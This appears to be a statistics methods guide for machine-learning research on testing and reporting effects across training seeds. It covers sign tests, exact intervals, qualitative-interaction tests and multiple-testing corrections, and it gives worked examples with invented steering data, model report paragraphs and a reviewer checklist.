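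Results from the same seed are evidently related, since seed 3 has the largest effect in every row. Combining the first three rows into 15 correct predictions out of 15 (p = 0.00006) would therefore be a mistake.

With so few seeds, sign agreement works best as a supplement to an interval. Mahmood and colleagues found that shuffling the order of sensor records removed useful information in all five seeds, and also reported intervals. They call an effect consistent across their two groups of homes only if it has the same sign in both and both intervals exclude zero.

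### Why run–noun pairs are not independent

With the variances given earlier, about 110 of the small model's 180 run–noun pairs would have a positive effect. A sign test on those 180 pairs gives p of about 0.004, the same as if all nine runs were positive. But only six of the nine runs have a positive average effect, and a sign test on the nine runs gives p = 0.51.

Typical counts of positive nouns in the nine runs, out of 20 each, would be 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 11, 7, 5 and 2. Independent coin tosses would almost never produce counts as uneven as 19 or 2. Once a run has a strong positive effect, nearly all of its nouns are positive, so its other nouns add little evidence about the recipe.

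Suppose the true average effect is zero, but runs and nouns vary as much as they do here. The number of positive pairs would then have a standard deviation of about 20, compared with 6.7 under the binomial distribution. The pooled test would give a significant result in about half of such studies, instead of the intended one in 20.

### Tests over runs and tests over nouns

A researcher can avoid pooling by averaging over the nouns before counting runs, or over the runs before counting nouns. For a claim about one model, the researcher can count nouns within a single run. These are typical results for the three models:

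| What the researcher counts | Small | Medium | Large | What the result applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs, averaged over nouns | 6 of 9, p = 0.51 | 7 of 9, p = 0.18 | 9 of 9, p = 0.004 | New runs, tested on these 20 nouns |
| Nouns, averaged over runs | 13 of 20, p = 0.26 | 17 of 20, p = 0.003 | 15 of 20, p = 0.04 | New nouns, averaged over these nine runs |
| Nouns in the run with the lowest effect | 2 of 20, p < 0.001 | 5 of 20, p = 0.04 | 13 of 20, p = 0.26 | New nouns in that run |

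In the medium model, 17 of 20 nouns have a positive effect when averaged over the nine runs. This is good evidence that steering works on average across these runs for nouns in general, but we can infer little from it about a tenth run. In the lowest run, only five of the 20 nouns have a positive effect.

The p-values in the last row are valid only if the researcher chose the run for a reason other than its result, for instance because it is the model in use. Liao and Liang also tested within single runs, and found very small p-values for effects in opposite directions.

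An effect can be significant in a test over runs and in a test over nouns without being significant for new runs and new nouns together. Suppose the average effect is 0.20, and differences between runs and between nouns each contribute a standard error of 0.08. Either t-test has a ratio of 0.20/0.08 = 2.5, which is significant with nine runs or 20 nouns. For new runs tested on new nouns, both sources of error apply, so the standard error is about √(0.08² + 0.08²) = 0.113 and the ratio falls to 1.8, which is not significant. Sign tests have the same problem, because each one holds either the runs or the nouns fixed. A joint claim requires an interval that includes both variances, or a bootstrap that resamples both runs and nouns.

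### How large the share of positive runs could be

A p-value doesn't show how common positive runs are. An exact binomial interval does, by finding every share that is reasonably compatible with the count. Its lower end is the share at which the observed number of positive runs, or more, would occur 2.5 percent of the time. For nine of nine, this is the solution of

share⁹ = 0.025

which is 0.66. The upper end works in the same way for low counts.

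| Positive runs | Observed share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.67 | 0.30 to 0.93 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.78 | 0.40 to 0.97 |
| 9 of 9 | 1.00 | 0.66 to 1 |

Even when all nine runs show a positive effect, the effect could still be negative in a third of all runs from the same training recipe. Showing that it is positive in at least 90 percent of them would take about 36 runs, all positive.

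The earlier 0.4 percent estimate for the large model is much lower because it assumes a normal distribution. The exact interval also allows for a separate cluster of reversed runs that the study happened to miss.

Some calculators use the Wilson interval, an approximation that is usually narrower than the exact interval. For ten positive results out of 12, openMetaAnalysis' *Vote counting* gives an interval of 55 to 95 percent, while the exact one is 52 to 98 percent. Binghamton University's *Sign Test* reports the exact interval with the p-value. For eight positive results out of ten, the interval is 44 to 97 percent and p = 0.109.

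### No consistent sign, or real effects of both signs

A sign test can be non-significant because the effects are all close to zero and their signs depend on noise, or because steering really helps some runs and harms others. Suppose a model has effects of 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.02, −0.05, −0.10 and −0.15. Six of nine are positive, as in the small model, so the sign test gives p = 0.51 for both, even though the small model's negative effects go down to −0.8.

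Medical statisticians call real effects of both signs a qualitative interaction. The standard test for one, which Gail and Simon published in 1985, has a different null hypothesis from the sign test: that no run has a negative true effect, or that no run has a positive one. For equally precise runs, the calculation has three steps:

1. Square each effect and divide it by the squared standard error.
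2. Add up the results for the positive runs, and separately for the negative runs.
3. Take the smaller sum, Q. It is large only if there is strong evidence of effects in both directions.

The test described in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (2020) measures how far the estimates are from the nearest set of effects that all have the same sign.

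SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* gives the formula for the p-value. With S runs, it is

p = Σ P(χ²(h) > Q) × C(S − 1, h) / 2^(S − 1)

The sum runs from h = 1 to S − 1, and χ²(h) is a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom. For nine runs, Q must exceed 10.15 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

With 20 nouns per run, the squared standard error is 0.018. The small model's negative effects are −0.2, −0.4 and −0.8, and their squares add up to 0.84. Dividing this sum by 0.018 gives 46.7.

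| Model | Positive runs | Sign test p | Q | Gail–Simon p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects near zero | 6 of 9 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 0.70 |
| Small | 6 of 9 | 0.51 | 46.7 | < 0.001 |
| Medium | 7 of 9 | 0.18 | 9.4 | 0.065 |
| Large | 9 of 9 | 0.004 | 0 | About 1 |

The small model clearly has effects of both signs, although the sign test finds no consistent direction. If even one run has a truly negative effect, the recipe can produce reversed runs, but this doesn't show how often it does.

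### When runs share their targets

The Gail–Simon test assumes errors in different runs are independent. Using the same 20 nouns in every run breaks this assumption when the claim is about nouns in general.

This can cause false positives. As an extreme case, suppose one run has a large positive effect, while the other eight have no true effect and share the same error. If that error is negative, all eight estimates are negative, and the test will find effects of both signs 13 percent of the time. *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* (Miller, Molinari and Stoye, 2024) shows that a positive correlation does not cause this problem when there are only two estimates. Two runs chosen in advance differ in sign at the 5 percent level if their estimates have opposite signs and each is at least 1.64 standard errors from zero.

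A researcher with nine runs can avoid the problem by limiting the claim to the nouns tested. The crossed model treats the remaining noise as independent between runs. The squared standard error falls from 0.018 to 0.0065, and Q for the medium model rises from 9.4 to about 26, with p < 0.001. So steering does have the opposite effect in at least one medium-model run for these 20 nouns, though the evidence is weaker for nouns in general.

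### More powerful tests for reversed runs

*Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the Gail–Simon test as biased and not very powerful. In *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996) give the example of a trial with ten medical centres and an 80 percent chance of detecting the average effect. If eight centres have effects 1.5 times the average and two have reversed effects as large as the average, the Gail–Simon test will detect the reversal at most 35 percent of the time. A non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that all the effects share a sign.

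Low power is easier to fix in language models than in medicine, because adding targets costs much less than recruiting patients. An effect of −0.1 is less than one standard error from zero with 20 nouns, but 3.7 standard errors with 500.

Other tests make better use of the same data. *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) describes a range test that uses only the highest and lowest effects. Its inventors claim it has more power when only a few groups have reversed effects.

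The method in *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (Zhao, Small and Su, 2017) tests for negative effects by ignoring the runs with positive estimates and doubling the one-sided p-values of the rest to allow for this selection. It then corrects for the number of runs that remain, and repeats the process for positive effects. Both tests must be significant to conclude that the sign varies.

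With the larger standard error, the two negative runs in the medium model have one-sided p-values of 0.228 and 0.0014. Doubling the smaller p-value, and doubling it again because two runs remain, gives 0.006. The Gail–Simon test gave a higher value, 0.065, because it allows for up to eight runs that could have been negative by chance. The basic form of the conditional test also assumes independent errors, so the problem of shared nouns remains.

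The choice of test matters in real data too. Gail and Simon examined a breast cancer trial in which adding a drug seemed to help one of four groups of patients and harm the other three. Their test gave p = 0.088, while the conditional test, applied to the same data in *Simultaneous directional inference* (Heller and Solari, 2023), gave p = 0.040. The study plan should therefore name one test in advance.

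### Counting the truly reversed runs

Heller and Solari also show how to put a lower limit on the number of effects with each sign. One simple method is Holm's procedure, which corrects for testing many runs. The researcher sorts the nine two-sided p-values, one for each run, from lowest to highest and compares them with 0.05/9, 0.05/8 and so on up to 0.05, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The researcher then assigns each run before that point the sign of its estimate. If the errors are independent and normal, the chance of assigning even one wrong sign is at most 5 percent.

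For the 20 nouns tested, the standard error of each run is √0.0065, or about 0.08:

| Model | Reliably positive | Reliably negative | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Large | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The undecided runs have effects of 0.1 in the small model and −0.1 in the medium one. These counts describe the nine runs already trained, so the exact interval is still needed for the share of all runs the recipe could produce.

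### Tests that use the size of the effects

The sign-flip permutation test assumes, as its null hypothesis, that the seed-level means are distributed symmetrically around zero, so an effect of +0.9 was as likely as one of −0.9. The researcher reverses the signs in every possible combination, which gives 2⁹ = 512 data sets for nine runs, and calculates the average of each. The p-value is the proportion of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed average.

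The Wilcoxon signed-rank test has the same null hypothesis but replaces the size of each effect with its rank. Ignoring sign, the smallest effect gets rank 1 and the largest gets rank 9, and tied effects share the average of their ranks. In the medium model, the negative effects −0.1 and −0.4 have ranks 1 and 3.5, which sum to 4.5 out of a total of 45. Only 16 of the 512 sign patterns give a split at least this uneven, so p = 16/512 = 0.031.

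| Model | Sign test | Signed-rank test | Sign-flip test | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Medium | 0.18 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| Large | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | < 0.001 |

The medium model's effect is significant in every test except the sign test, because its positive effects are mostly larger than its negative ones. These tests support the claim that the effect is positive on average, but not that it is positive in a large majority of runs.

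The average effect and the effect in most runs can have opposite signs. For example, if seven runs have an effect of −0.1 and two have an effect of +3, the average is positive but most effects are negative. The permutation and signed-rank tests are also sensitive to asymmetry, so a significant result can come from a skewed distribution rather than a shift away from zero.

Neither of these tests solves the problem of too few seeds. With five runs there are only 32 sign patterns, so the lowest p-value either test can give is 0.0625, the same as for the sign test.

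### Testing many components and sizes

A researcher who tests all 144 heads of a 160M model in nine runs should expect false positives. If each head's effect were equally likely to be positive or negative in every run, about 5.6 heads on average would have the same sign in at least eight runs, which is enough for p < 0.05. If the heads also behaved independently, there would be a 43 percent chance that at least one had the same sign in all nine runs.

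The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads, the corrected threshold is p < 0.00035. Nine runs are too few to reach it. Reaching it would take 13 runs whose effects all have the same sign.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected proportion of false positives among the reported heads. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest position i at which the p-value is no greater than 0.05 × i/144. All heads up to that position count as significant. With nine runs, no head can pass unless at least 12 heads each show the same sign in every run. Guo and colleagues applied this correction to all 94 reported tests. A sign test over their five seeds could not have passed, because the threshold is at most 0.05.

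Choosing one head using some of the runs and testing only that head in the rest avoids most of this correction. This leaves fewer runs for the test, so it works better with a large collection of seeds than with nine.

Testing several model sizes also requires a correction, but a milder one. With three sizes, the large model's p-value of 0.004 is still below the corrected threshold of 0.05/3 = 0.017. But this does not show that the large model differs from the medium one. Fisher's exact test, comparing the large model's nine positive runs out of nine with the medium model's seven out of nine, gives p = 0.47.

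## Writing the result so that a reader can judge it

If a report shows the effect in every run, readers can check whether they agree with the author's summary. They can't check this from an average or a p-value alone.

### The minimum report

For each model size, a paper should give:

1. the effect in every run, in a table or a plot
2. the number of runs and held-out targets, and what the seed changed
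3. the average effect with its confidence interval, and whether the interval covers new targets
4. the prediction interval for one further run
5. the number of positive, negative and zero effects, with an exact interval for the share of positive runs
6. the between-seed variance or its square root, with measurement noise removed
7. every run that failed or that the researchers excluded, with the reason

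The second item matters because "averaged over five seeds" can mean several things. Xu recommends at least five seeds for a surprising result, but each of those seeds draws a new set of random control heads in the same model. Paulo and Belrose varied the seed of a sparse autoencoder. Neither method measures how much the language model's training runs differ.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, report nearly all of this compactly. They tested a training choice, not an internal component: whether to keep groups of rows in each weight matrix at right angles to one another. These are the changes in loss for a 360M model, in thousandths, so a positive number means that the constraint made the model worse:

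| Tokens per parameter | Rows per group | Seed 42 | Seed 1234 | Seed 5678 | Average | 95% interval | Worse seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | +2.1 | −1.8 | +2.2 | +0.81 | −4.89 to 6.50 | 2 of 3 |
| 40 | 32 | +4.4 | +4.8 | +6.4 | +5.19 | 2.54 to 7.83 | 3 of 3 |
| 154 | 8 | +1.8 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +1.10 | −0.33 to 2.54 | 3 of 3 |
| 154 | 32 | +4.1 | +3.5 | +3.5 | +3.71 | 2.79 to 4.63 | 3 of 3 |

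In the third row, all three seeds got worse but the interval includes zero, so the count and the interval each give information that the other doesn't. Hu and colleagues also identify a seed that diverged in another configuration, leaving only two usable runs there.

They support their main claim, that the constraint brings no gain, by reporting the largest improvement consistent with each interval. For groups of eight rows, this is 4.9 thousandths with the shorter training and 0.3 thousandths with the longer. Readers can then decide whether a gain of that size would matter, which they couldn't do from "not significant" alone.

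### Model paragraphs for the three sizes

The following paragraphs report the invented steering data. Each covers nine runs and 20 held-out nouns, and "reliably" means that an effect is statistically significant after correction for testing nine runs.

For the small model:

> The effects in the nine runs were 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.8. They averaged 0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.63), with a between-seed standard deviation of 0.56 and a prediction interval of −1.18 to 1.58 for another run. Six of the nine effects were positive (exact interval for the share, 30 to 93 percent). On these nouns, five runs had a reliably positive effect and three had a reliably negative one. No run failed, and we excluded none. Steering can work in either direction under this recipe, and we cannot tell which is more common.

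The sentence "Steering had no effect in the small model (mean 0.20, p = 0.32)" would be faulty because it hides that steering reliably changed the verb preference in eight of the nine runs. Steering multiplied the odds of the plural verb by 2.5 in one run and divided them by 2.2 in another.

For the medium model:

> The effects were 1.3, 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4. They averaged 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.92), with a between-seed standard deviation of 0.54 and a prediction interval of −0.82 to 1.82. Seven of the nine were positive (exact interval 40 to 97 percent). On these nouns, seven runs had a reliably positive effect and one had a reliably negative effect. No run failed, and we excluded none. Steering favours the plural verb on average, but a new run could have the opposite effect.

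Many papers would shorten this to "0.50 ± 0.54". Readers may not know whether 0.54 is a standard deviation, a standard error or half a confidence interval. Even if they do, they can't tell how many runs had a negative effect. Eight runs at 0.32 and one at 1.94 would give the same average and standard deviation, though all nine effects are positive.

Another faulty version reports only the best seed: "Steering shifted the log-odds by 1.3 (20 nouns, p < 0.001)." The statement is true of one model, but its effect is 2.6 times the average. If effects follow a normal distribution, the best of nine runs is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best run exaggerates the effect even when every measurement is exact.

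For the large model:

> The effects in the nine runs were 0.5, 0.45, 0.4, 0.4, 0.35, 0.3, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2. Their mean was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.42 for these nouns and 0.12 to 0.58 for nouns in general. The prediction interval for a new run on the same nouns was 0.11 to 0.59. All nine effects were positive (exact interval for the share of positive runs, 66 to 100 percent). The between-seed standard deviation was 0.05, and measurement noise alone could explain the differences between runs. No run failed, and we excluded none. Steering consistently favours the plural verb, although we cannot rule out a minority of exceptions from nine runs.

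A pooled p-value would be a faulty way to report this result, as in "Steering favoured the plural verb (n = 180, p < 10⁻¹¹)." The direction is right, but the test treats 180 measurements from only nine runs and 20 nouns as independent, which is pseudoreplication, and the sentence omits the number of runs and nouns. A test that accounts for variation across both, so that the result generalises to new runs and nouns, gives a p-value of about 0.005.

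### Wording for four verdicts

| Verdict | When to use it | Example wording |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | At least six runs, all with the same sign, and a prediction interval that excludes zero | "The effect was positive in all nine runs, and we expect it to be positive in most further runs of this recipe." |
| Mostly one sign | The sign test over runs is significant, but the result does not qualify as consistent | "The effect was positive in 18 of 20 runs (exact interval 68 to 99 percent), so exceptions are likely." |
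| Both signs present | At least one run is reliably positive and at least one reliably negative | "The effect was reliably positive in five runs and reliably negative in three, so its sign depends on the run." |
| Undetermined | None of the above | "Nine runs do not settle the sign. The average effect lies between −0.06 and 0.10." |

The large model is consistent, and the small and medium models have both signs present. Seven positive runs out of nine are too few to call the medium model mostly positive as well. A result can be mostly positive and also have both signs present, for example if 18 runs are reliably positive and two are reliably negative, and the paper should then report both verdicts. A result with three positive runs out of three is undetermined. These cut-offs are conventions, so researchers should choose them before they see the results.

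The early-training edit that Dahiya and Blondin made in nine 160M Pythia runs is a real example of a consistent result. Their table lists every effect, from +0.582 to +1.508, so a reader can calculate the intervals the paper omits. The confidence interval for the mean is 0.86 to 1.29, and the prediction interval is 0.39 to 1.77. A reader can also work out from the table that they divided the sum of squared deviations by nine to get their standard deviation of 0.267. The usual sample formula divides by eight and gives 0.284. The prediction interval is only approximate, because three of the runs varied only the data order and three only the initial weights.

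The verdict applies only to the intervention and score the researchers used. The edit raised the score in all nine runs, but the model then preferred the right name in only five. Dahiya and Blondin also state that these nine runs did not test the attention heads they consider responsible.

### Two studies of training on formal languages first

Two 2026 studies of one training method show how reporting choices affect what readers can conclude. The method adds a short phase on artificial bracket sequences before training on ordinary text, and the effect is the difference this phase makes. Neither study intervenes on an internal component, so they illustrate reporting but don't provide evidence about mechanisms.

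Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, measured how many training tokens the extra phase saved in reaching the same loss. They combined six natural languages, four bracket languages and two tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens), and trained three seeds for each combination. For their smallest models, they marked each of the 48 combinations as a gain in all three runs, a loss in all three, or mixed:

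| Tokenizer | Gain | Mixed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| Expected from coin tosses | 3 | 18 | 3 |

The labels show that a single run would have given an unreliable answer in nearly half the combinations. But three matching signs are weak evidence for any one combination. The Gemma counts are not far from what coin tosses would produce, so some of its five gains are probably luck. The Llama models gained much more often than they would by chance. The combinations are probably not independent, though, because those with the same language, tokenizer and seed seem to share a baseline model.

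The labels also don't show the size of each effect. For Czech with the Llama tokenizer and 128 bracket types, the savings were 18.9, 19.9 and 0.9 percent, which counts as a gain. With the Gemma tokenizer and 64 bracket types, they were +1.0, +19.0 and −11.0 percent, which counts as mixed. The second set averages +3.0 percent, with a t interval from −34 to +40. Readers can calculate the average and interval because Riazhskykh and colleagues list their individual runs in an appendix.

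Yamaguchi and colleagues tested larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters, and ran nearly every configuration once. They call a gain stable if its average exceeds its standard deviation across checkpoints in the second half of training. A gain that is stable in this sense persists within one run, but another seed might not reproduce it. They repeated one configuration, a 3-billion-parameter model, with three seeds:

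| Outcome | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | 95% t interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks, in points | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 | +1.5 to +2.1 |
| BLiMP grammar test, in points | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 | −1.3 to +1.8 |
| Loss on a retrieval test (negative is better) | −0.073 | +0.014 | −0.040 | −0.142 to +0.076 |

The interval supports the main gain in this configuration, but three runs are too few to call the gain consistent. The grammar effect is undetermined. Yamaguchi and colleagues write that they found no consistent evidence for a grammatical explanation of the gains, which fits these numbers. It would go too far to say that the extra phase does not improve grammar, because the interval includes an improvement of 1.8 points.

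The configuration repeated with extra seeds had the largest gain at its model size, so it was the least likely to show a reversal. With another data mixture, the single-run effect was −0.5 points at 1 billion parameters and 0.0 at 3 billion. Running extra seeds with that mixture would have been a harder test of the main claim.

The two studies are compatible. Riazhskykh and colleagues trained smaller models on about 655 million tokens, in batches of 32 sequences. Yamaguchi and colleagues used 21 billion tokens and batches of 512, and suggest that larger batches may make the results less dependent on the seed.

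### Following up a mixed result

When the effect is positive in some runs and negative in others, the next step is to look for a measurable property that separates the two groups. It could be the rule a run follows when two cues disagree, the strength of a backup head, or the step at which the mechanism formed. The researcher has to measure this property without using the effect itself.

Such a search makes sense only if the runs really differ. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares networks with and without memory on the same 30 training seeds, calculates the fraction of the variance between runs that comes from evaluation noise, called the noise share. This share is very low in the small model but high in the invented large one, where most of the variance to be explained would be noise.

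With nine runs, a property can easily separate the signs by chance. In the small model, three of the nine runs are negative. An unrelated property splits the runs perfectly if those three have its three lowest or three highest values. There are 84 ways to choose three runs from nine, so the probability is 2/84, or 2.4 percent. Trying many properties makes a perfect split likely:

| Positive and negative runs | One unrelated property | At least one of 30 |
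|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 2.4% | 51% |
| 7 and 2 | 5.6% | 82% |
| 8 and 1 | 22% | 99.9% |

The last column assumes that the 30 properties are independent. If a researcher tries the attention scores of all 144 heads in a 160M model, at least one score will almost certainly split the small model's runs perfectly.

Riazhskykh and colleagues ran such a search over languages, comparing the savings with more than 20 linguistic properties. They had expected one bracket language to help most with languages in which grammatical links often cross, but found no stable correlation. A few other properties correlated with the savings in the Gemma models, but they conclude that there is almost no relation overall. With only six languages, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and 20 properties unrelated to the savings would produce one such correlation on average.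 Finding the same correlation in several seeds gives only limited protection against chance results, because every seed uses the same six languages.

A researcher who finds a promising property should write down the cut-off and which side of it should be positive, train new seeds, and predict each new run's sign from the property before measuring the effect. If nine new runs split six to three and every prediction is right, a one-sided Fisher's exact test gives p = 1/84 = 0.012. If only one of the nine is negative, even perfect predictions give p = 1/9 = 0.11. When a third of a recipe's runs are negative, nine new runs will include fewer than two negative ones 14 percent of the time, so it's safer to plan for more than nine.

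A property that predicts the sign may not cause it. To test whether it does, the researcher has to change the property, for instance by ablating the backup head or adding documents in which the cues disagree, and check whether the sign changes too.

### When more seeds are hard to get

Repeating one training configuration is much better than repeating none, if the paper explains how the researchers chose it. This is an option even for large models, which researchers often say nobody can retrain several times. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated only one configuration because their 3-billion-parameter experiments had already used about 1.07 trillion training tokens. Fine-tuning takes less compute to repeat than full training, and its results can also vary a lot between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes how its researchers had compared recipes by single scores, then found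 after varying the seed that they had been reporting differences too small for their method to detect.

Repeating only some of the runs with new seeds also gives a rough threshold for reading single-run results. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapts image-recognition models and reports single runs in its comparison tables. To estimate the noise, the researchers retrained one configuration per dataset with two more seeds, then advised readers to treat differences below about one point as ties. Their own data suggest a higher threshold. The standard deviation across seeds was 4.1 points on one dataset and 0.92 on one of the steadier ones. Even at 0.92, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.92 = 1.3 points, so a one-point gap could easily be seed noise.

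Researchers who care about only one model, such as those auditing a deployed model, don't need to show that their results generalise. Trott accepts this in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, but argues that interpretability research usually aims at more general claims. If a paper about one model also draws conclusions about "language models", it needs to address generalisation.

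Results can also vary with the base model, not only the seed. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied models trained to have a known trait and scored how well interpretability methods detected it. Shuffling the training data made little difference to most scores, but changing the base model sometimes changed which training methods produced the most interpretable models. Testing several seeds of one base model would not have revealed this.

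The objection that small models may be a poor guide to large ones is largely correct. In Hu and colleagues' study, the average harm from groups of 32 rows fell from 5.2 thousandths at 360 million parameters to 1.9 at 1.3 billion and 0.8 at 3.1 billion, where the interval included zero. The seeds at 360 million gave the right sign but would have greatly overestimated the effect at the largest size.

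Using a small model's variance to estimate a large model's is as risky as using its average. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) examines how each stage of post-training changes a model's activations. For a stage that trains on preferences between pairs of answers, only one public checkpoint was available. The researchers measured run-to-run noise on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, using a version of that stage that took less compute. They did not use the result as the noise level for the public model because the procedures differed. Small models are still useful for showing that a sign can vary and for choosing which tests to run on the large one. A paper should report each size separately and, if the largest model was trained only once, state that its variance is unknown.

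### What a single-run paper can claim

A paper with one training run can still support three kinds of claim:

- The intervention has this effect in this model, with an interval over held-out targets.
- The recipe can produce a model with this effect, provided that the measurement is sound.
- A general claim such as "this head always helps" is false, if the run is a clear counterexample.

A result from a single training run can't support a claim about the recipe's average effect or the share of runs in which the effect is positive. One run at each model size is also too few to support a claim about how the effect changes with size.

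*Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), a paper on models that describe time series, is a good example of honest wording. It states that the researchers ran each training configuration once, lists the seeds they used, and warns that its confidence intervals "do not describe variation across training runs". A steering paper could include a similar statement: "We trained one model. The interval covers variation between nouns, and the effect could differ in size or sign in another training run."

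### What a reviewer should ask for

Much of what a reviewer needs costs the authors no new training:

1. What is the claim about: this model, the average run, most runs or the next run? The title and abstract should match the answer.
2. What did each seed change, and how many separately trained models are there?
3. What is the effect in every run, including runs that the authors left out?
4. Did the authors fix the sign convention, checkpoint and targets before measuring the effect?
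5. Does each p-value or interval treat runs, targets or both as a sample?
6. Could someone else recompute the numbers? *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) asks authors to report the exact intervention, its settings and thresholds, the datasets and the code in a structured form.
7. Did the controls get the same treatment? Krishnamachari asks authors to tune baselines by the same procedure as their own method. In a steering study, this means choosing the strength of a random control vector as carefully as that of the real one.
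8. If the paper presents a circuit, how much does it change when the authors resample the prompts? Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting this routinely, but it measures stability within one model and can't replace further training runs.

If a paper makes a claim about a training recipe but has only one training run, the reviewer should ask for more runs or a narrower claim. If the authors can't afford to retrain the model, it is fair to ask only for the narrower claim.
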